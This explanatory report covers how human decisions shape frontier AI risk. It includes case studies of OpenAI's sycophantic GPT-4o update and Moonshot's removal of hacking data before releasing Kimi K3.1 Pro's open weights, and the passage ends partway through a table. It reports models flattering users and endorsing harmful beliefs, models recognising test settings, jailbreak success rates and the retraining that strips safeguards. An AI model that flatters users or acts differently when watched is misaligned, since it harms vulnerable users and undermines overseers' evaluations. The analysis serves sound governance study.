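# How human decisions shape frontier AI risk through design, release, monitoring and regulation

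## What counts as a non-technical lever and who holds it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about virology, while other systems are built for one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The harm a frontier model does depends partly on its technology and partly on people's decisions, including what to train it to do, who may use it and who may take it off the market.

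An early policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), used the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The wider definition drops the condition about danger, which is useful because people often disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous.

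### Three groups of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely backed survey of AI risks. More than 100 experts wrote it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses a model to do harm. Fraudsters clone a relative's voice to obtain a money transfer, and criminal groups use models to find flaws in software and write malicious code. Misuse also includes using a model to help make biological or chemical weapons. A malfunction causes harm that nobody intended, such as when a model invents facts, writes faulty code or gives misleading medical advice. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain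 it.

Systemic risks come from widespread use, even where the models work and the users mean well. Jobs may disappear in some occupations, and skills may fade. The legal blog Inside Privacy picks out one concrete case from the survey, a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.)

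The evidence for these risks is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists many recorded incidents of misuse, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, but its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The grouping also matters when choosing a response, because closing a fraudster's account reduces misuse but does not help a clinician whose observational skills have weakened from lack of practice.

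### The lever and the tool

A non-technical lever is a decision by a person or institution that changes AI risk, even if it is carried out by technical means. Some levers involve no software, such as a law that requires companies to report accidents. Others are so closely tied to engineering work that people easily confuse the two.

A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those that score as dangerous. Building it is technical work, but someone still has to choose the score at which blocking starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A strict cutoff stops 95 of the dangerous requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A looser cutoff stops 80 and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Moving from the looser cutoff to the strict one therefore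 blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests to stop 15 more dangerous ones, or about 600 for each additional dangerous request stopped.

Better engineering can improve that ratio, but the company still has to decide whether 600 to one is acceptable. The non-technical lever is this choice of where to set the classifier's cutoff. The right choice depends on what the 15 requests might lead to, which could be an insulting poem or a nerve agent. It also depends on who sent the other 9,000, because a hospital laboratory that can't do its work loses more than a bored teenager does.

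### One model from training to withdrawal

Different people hold the levers at different points in a model's life. Only a few companies hold the first ones, because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

During training, the developer chooses the data, the behaviour to reward and the subjects the model should know little about. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to remove harmful material from the data. This method seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It can also make the model less useful, because customers pay for the same coding skill that attackers want. A cloud provider can also set conditions for developers that rent its chips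 because they lack enough of their own, and a legislature can restrict the use of data or attach duties to training runs above a certain size.

The developer's staff may then work with the model long before any customer sees it. Managers decide which tasks it gets, whether it can access the internet and whether a person must approve its actions. Outsiders have the least influence at this stage because they know the least about it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. A legislature can help outsiders learn more by requiring disclosure or by protecting employees who report a danger.

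Evaluators, who may be the developer's own team or an outside body, test models for dangerous abilities and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An outside evaluator can choose the tests and the standard of proof, but the developer usually decides how much of the model the evaluator may see. When access is limited, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how to give outsiders enough access for a rigorous check without leaking trade secrets or enabling misuse, and how to keep evaluators independent of the companies they examine.

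A developer decides both whether and how to release a model. It can keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, let other companies' software call it over the internet, or let customers retrain it for their own purposes. It can start by giving only selected users access, often for a limited time. It can also publish the model's parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. A customer who builds a product on the model makes further choices, such as which tools and data to connect and whether a human must approve the result.

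A government may also take part in the release decision. Under licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues raised as an option in 2023, a developer may not release a model without government approval. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026, there was still no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

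Once a hosted model is in use, its developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten filters. The customer sees things the developer may miss, such as how a medical chatbot behaves with actual patients. Regulators mostly know only what others tell them, so the rule on what companies must report is also a lever. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and incompatible with one another.

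If the risk turns out to be too high, the developer can add safeguards, halt the rollout or recall the model. A regulator with the legal power can order any of these steps. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically simple but disrupts every customer whose product depends on it. A developer cannot fully recall open weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users will find copies elsewhere.

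Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying damages may change what a company does much earlier. It is unclear how strong that pressure is, because victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility may lie with the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it or the user.

### Why better engineering leaves the choice open

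People still have to make these decisions because tests do not yet measure danger precisely and safeguards do not yet reliably stop it. It is reasonable to hope that safety research will solve both problems, which would make most of these decisions unnecessary.

Tests before release predict a model's behaviour in use only imperfectly. A model can answer multiple-choice questions using shortcuts that don't help with real tasks, and some models now distinguish test settings from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

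Safeguards are also only partly effective. Bengio and colleagues cite figures that developers reported for models released up to mid-2025. Attackers who had ten attempts to get past a model's defences with specially written inputs succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling. Developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, which helps. People still have to judge how many safeguards are enough and how much inconvenience to users they justify.

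The third obstacle is that even perfect tests would not show how much risk people ought to accept. Researchers can in principle estimate the probability and severity of a harm, which together make up its risk, although they have little history to work from for rare disasters. In American aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with frontier AI, where developers generally set their own limits in published safety frameworks and apply them in different ways. They add that there is no agreed method for combining different kinds of harm. For example, a model might slightly raise the risk of a chemical attack, somewhat raise the volume of fraud and erode privacy a little, but there is no common unit for totalling the three.

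### Acting early and acting late

Whoever holds a lever must also decide when to use it. The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Developers faced it in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. All three added safeguards without proof that the danger was real. The dilemma is worse for legislatures, because the best models improve from month to month and a major law usually takes years.

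Delay matters more when decisions are hard to reverse. Early choices can make later alternatives difficult or impossible, which is called path dependence, and in 2025 an expert group advising California's governor used it to argue for early action. Open weights are the extreme case, because no later rule can recall them. But early rules can also be hard to change, and a legislature that writes the wrong measure into law may need years to replace it. For example, some governments tied duties to the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found large gains in letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

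Decision-makers often try to avoid the dilemma by asking about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if a search engine already yields the same instructions. It works poorly for a series of releases because each one can raise the baseline for the next. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk of some kind of attack by 10% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

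A decision can permit serious harm or block real benefits, and Anderljung and colleagues warned of both overregulating and moving too slowly. The blocked benefits are easy to overlook because they rarely enter an incident database. A limit on help with hacking also slows the people who look for security flaws in order to repair them, and keeping weights closed can shut out researchers in poorer countries who could never afford to train a model themselves. But much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties rather than on the company that chose it, and a company that delays for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The pressures on developers and regulators probably push them toward different mistakes, so it matters who decides.

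### Five questions for every case

Judging such a decision afterwards comes down to the same five questions each time.

1. What did the deciders know? The fair test is the evidence they had or could have obtained at the time, including any warnings they set aside.
2. What did they choose? The answer should name the person or body that held the lever, and the options they turned down.
3. What happened next? This covers harms, near misses and changes in how people used the model.
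4. What did the choice cost? Blocked requests, delayed research and lost access count here, along with money.
5. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The last question is the hardest, and the verdict usually depends on it. If a company releases a model behind strict safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried. A rival may have released a similar model a month later, in which case holding back delayed the risk by a month. Comparing the outcome with similar models or with the period before the decision can narrow the possibilities, but rarely to one.

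## How a training choice and a launch decision made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's staff had chosen what to reward in training and had approved the launch.

Researchers call the fault sycophancy. Users are often right, so a useful definition has to exclude cases where agreeing with them is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, a preference or a user's view of themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it.

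### Five days in April

OpenAI published a short account of the episode in the week it withdrew the update, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer account dates the start of the rollout to Thursday 24 April and its completion to the next day. The company expected users to notice little change and gave few details about the update, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

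Users noticed the flattery at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

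Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its May account, OpenAI said that as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

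### How ratings become behaviour

OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. Staff decide how much each signal counts.

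For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to click soon after reading, when they know how an answer felt but often can't yet know whether it was right. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose their savings next year, and the rating will not change. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

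The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks whether to put their savings into a café. One candidate answer is candid about the likely losses, and the other praises the plan. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal, and the flattering one scores 0.5. In user ratings, the candid answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Suppose the developer also wants answers to feel personal and adds a signal for that, on which the candid answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

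| Weights in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% main, 30% user ratings | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 70% main, 30% personal feel | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 40% main, 30% user ratings, 30% personal feel | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Adding user ratings alone cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.06, and adding personal feel alone cuts it to 0.09. A team that tested only one of these changes would still see the candid answer win and could reasonably approve the change. But the two cuts, 0.24 and 0.21, add up to 0.45, which is more than the original lead, so making both changes pushes the model towards flattery. Tracking the size of the lead as well as the winner would give a team some warning.

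Real ratings probably favour flattery less than my numbers do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people had compared chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets. The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

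The results also depended on who was judging and what they were judging. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection with annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably more like the ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so OpenAI's diagnosis could still be right. But the study suggests that a developer can reduce the problem without giving up on human feedback, by choosing whose ratings to collect and how to balance them.

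### The evidence at launch

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

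The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the launch review tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the review.

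The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. In its May account, OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account makes the warning much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

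OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison praised OpenAI's May account, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers.

The A/B results also deserved less weight than they appeared to. OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so a good result was expected and gave little independent evidence that the answers were sound. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour these results, because by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company.

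### What OpenAI changed

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman acknowledged on X that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. They report that going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep.

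OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality. This would apply even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

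The best proof that the rules work would be OpenAI holding back an update because its testers objected. Outsiders rarely hear about launches that didn't happen, so they have to rely mainly on published test scores. The first scores were encouraging. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, by grading answers for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

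These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company had trained the model to do well on this kind of grade. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that such training teaches a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. A lower score can't rule this out, because it reflects only the flattery that the grader detects. The essay still describes the change as a large short-term improvement.

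OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to improve responses to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. But OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in the linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

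A launch in August 2026 tested the new rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an update to ChatGPT's models, includes deliberately difficult simulated conversations with users at risk of self-harm. These conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live testing, and said it would keep monitoring.

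That decision is hard to reconcile with the promise to block launches even when live tests look good. But it was better informed than the one in April 2025. OpenAI had measured the problem and published the result, and it used its live test to look for bad responses instead of checking whether users were pleased. A live test can still miss rare failures. The report also has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare the new models with the 2025 figures. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its next flagship had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

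Sycophancy can also return after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A model that passes a sycophancy test at launch could therefore become more sycophantic when the company adds a memory feature, and the company could miss the change unless it tests the model with that feature switched on.

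### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used their feedback to adjust the personality of later models and let users choose a friendlier tone.

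OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though outside developers could still use it in their software. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them used the developer access to build their own replacements.

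Their loss is a drawback of the safer policy. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some users to grieve as they would for a friend. Strong attachment is poor evidence that the model was good for them, since someone dependent on it would protest just as hard. OpenAI admitted in January 2026 that its newer models still refused some requests unnecessarily and could sound preachy.

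### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits concern much graver harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant, went along with his thoughts and discouraged him from talking to his mother. As of July 2026 no court had tested these claims at trial, according to *Sycophancy*, an article in the Italian trade publication Digitalic. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but this does not establish what caused Raine's death.

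Other suits target different decisions. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ and that OpenAI failed to flag his conversations for human review. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* covers a complaint in which an anonymous woman alleges that the model reinforced her former partner's delusions while he stalked her, and that OpenAI's staff restored his account after the company had flagged him as a threat.

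Kristie Carrier's suit over the death of her daughter Alice also concerns monitoring. It alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times from January 2024 to July 2025 and that OpenAI alerted no one. Some of those messages predate GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* links the case to earlier complaints that OpenAI, to beat Google, squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week before the launch.

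State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Many of the private suits are proceeding together in California.

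The findings outside court are narrower. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

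The April update alone can explain little of this. It was in general use for about four days, while most of the conversations in these lawsuits went on for weeks or months. The complaints are more relevant to how GPT-4o behaved throughout the time it was available and how OpenAI monitored it.

### Poor judgement or missing measurements

OpenAI's best defence is that it had no measurement to weigh against the good results. In its May account, OpenAI gives no figure for how often testers have vague doubts about updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt might release very little. Sycophancy is also hard to measure, because a test must first establish whether the user deserves agreement. Even in 2026, the language model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used as a grader disagreed with human verdicts in about 8% of the cases they checked.

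But Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, had been measuring sycophancy since it developed a test in 2022. That test might not have caught HH's particular style, but it shows that the problem was known and could be measured. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were already working on a test. In March Altman had forwarded to colleagues several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So OpenAI lacked a finished test because it had earlier chosen to measure other things first.

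Even without a finished test, OpenAI staff could also have compared a few hundred replies from HH and its predecessor, or delayed the update while they looked into the testers' concern. The company expected the change to be subtle, so a short delay would probably have done users little harm. On this evidence, OpenAI misjudged the launch, and the gap it had left in its testing made that mistake easier to make.

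Holding HH back would have spared users about four days of GPT-4o's worst flattery, but they would still have been using the earlier version, GG. Being able to restore an old version within a day is a good argument for launching on incomplete evidence, but only if someone notices the fault. GG had been in use for about a month before HH made the problem obvious, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

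## Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before an irreversible release

OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o within a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The model's hacking ability had been growing in training, so Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release.

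### What a developer gives up

Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model on their own machines, where its developer can't see what they ask for. They can retrain it to write better Swahili or to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't revoke their access, and if it publishes a corrected version, people can keep using the old one.

Moonshot's licence allows people to use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions, both aimed at large businesses. One requires a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms won't deter criminals, though they can bind a cloud provider.

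Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. No home computer can realistically run a model that large. But a well-funded criminal group can rent machines that can, and other companies can host the model for paying customers.

The important decisions therefore have to come before publication. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders could test the model for twelve days while Moonshot could still withdraw it.

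### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot already had a warning about its previous model, Kimi K3, which British and American government testers had assessed in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

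*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, the model became steadily better at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with this data left in, for comparison.

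Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.2 points over K3, and removing the data reduced that gain by about a sixth, to 47.7 points.

Counting failures makes the effect look larger, because the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. That increase matters more to someone attacking one particular well-defended system than to a criminal who will take any victim, since a model that fails on one target will probably succeed on the next.

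### What the hacking test measures

Each task in the test concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on. Such attacks are a realistic danger because many organisations are slow to install fixes for publicly known flaws.

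The score does not show how well the model finds unknown flaws without a hint, whether it can move through a company's network unnoticed, or how much retraining would restore the lost ability. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, but publishing a comparison with and without a safeguard is unusual and useful, and other developers could do the same.

Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found that K3.1 Pro had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model on the evaluator's tests. Artificial Analysis also found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models. Users can train an open model not to refuse, but many never retrain models, so refusals would still have stopped some of them.

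### How filtering performs in experiments

Filtering removes text on a subject before the model learns from it. Developers can instead train a finished model to refuse requests about the subject, or try to make it forget the subject (unlearning). These methods tend to hide knowledge that is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining can consistently undo them within several hundred steps.

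To test filtering, the researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without biology relevant to weapons. They first used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they dropped all of these, about 8% of the initial training documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

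The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the models on the removed material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of retraining, more than ten times as much as models whose protections were added after training. That resistance would frustrate an amateur, but 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion from which the models originally learned, so the result gives little assurance against an attacker with a large budget.

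Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. Putting the information in the prompt and also retraining the model defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested filtering whole documents and filtering individual tokens, which can remove a medical phrase from a biology article and keep the rest. Their largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models did about as well as guessing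 on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but K3.1 Pro is more than 1,000 times the size of the largest model in that study.

A developer can also push a model away from a subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did this with medical text, in addition to filtering. At a billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical retraining text to match an unfiltered model as a model protected only by filtering did. This still does not guarantee lasting protection. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that even complete filtering does not determine how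 quickly a model can learn the subject later.

All of these experiments filtered data before the models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot filtered it after K3 had been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, and K3 could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Removing the cyberattack data limited what the model learned afterwards but probably left most of its earlier skill in place. K3.1 Pro may therefore not resist retraining as the models in the experiments did.

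### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialist material that a model doesn't need for writing contracts or programs. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for models built for biology. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

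Hacking overlaps with ordinary work much more than making a biological weapon does. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can fail, write a program and correct it when it doesn't run. A good programmer needs the same skills. An agent can also quickly try an attack on a test machine, see the error and try again, so it can work out things it never read, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon has to do slow and difficult laboratory work.

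K3.1 Pro fits this explanation, since its score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed the security data. Colville concludes that as long as general coding ability keeps improving, filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it.

Removing the data also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to know whether a flaw is exploitable before they decide how urgently to repair it. To reduce this problem, a developer could publish a version without the ability and give the stronger version only to vetted defenders, much as Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that produces models with and without a chosen ability from a single training run, with results close to those of filtering. Moonshot already has an unfiltered version that it could share in this way.

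### The case for publishing

Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The low cost of using an open model makes this more plausible. When the testing company Vals ran models against simulated corporate networks in November 2026, an attack cost $2–3 with an open DeepSeek model and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. A small hospital could afford to test its network far more often at the lower price, but criminals would also pay less for attacks.

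Publishing also helps researchers and competitors. Safety researchers can study a published model's internals and retrain it, which most companies don't allow with their closed models. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Open models appeal to poorer countries because they offer independence. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that African governments have no say in the American decisions that can cut off their access to hosted models. A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. It still needs expensive machines or a host it trusts, but it can choose among several hosts. China's government promotes open models with a similar argument about shared benefits, which also serves its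 diplomacy.

### The case against and the lag behind closed models

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This shows that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without one.

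Giving both sides the same tool at the same time may also favour the attacker. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a repair and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't installed it. If defenders can use the best closed models first, the lag between closed and open models gives them time to repair flaws before an equally capable model is available for download.

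In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. In hacking the gap may now be smaller, though it depends on the test. IT之家 gives launch scores on two public tests of exploit writing:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | 34.5 |
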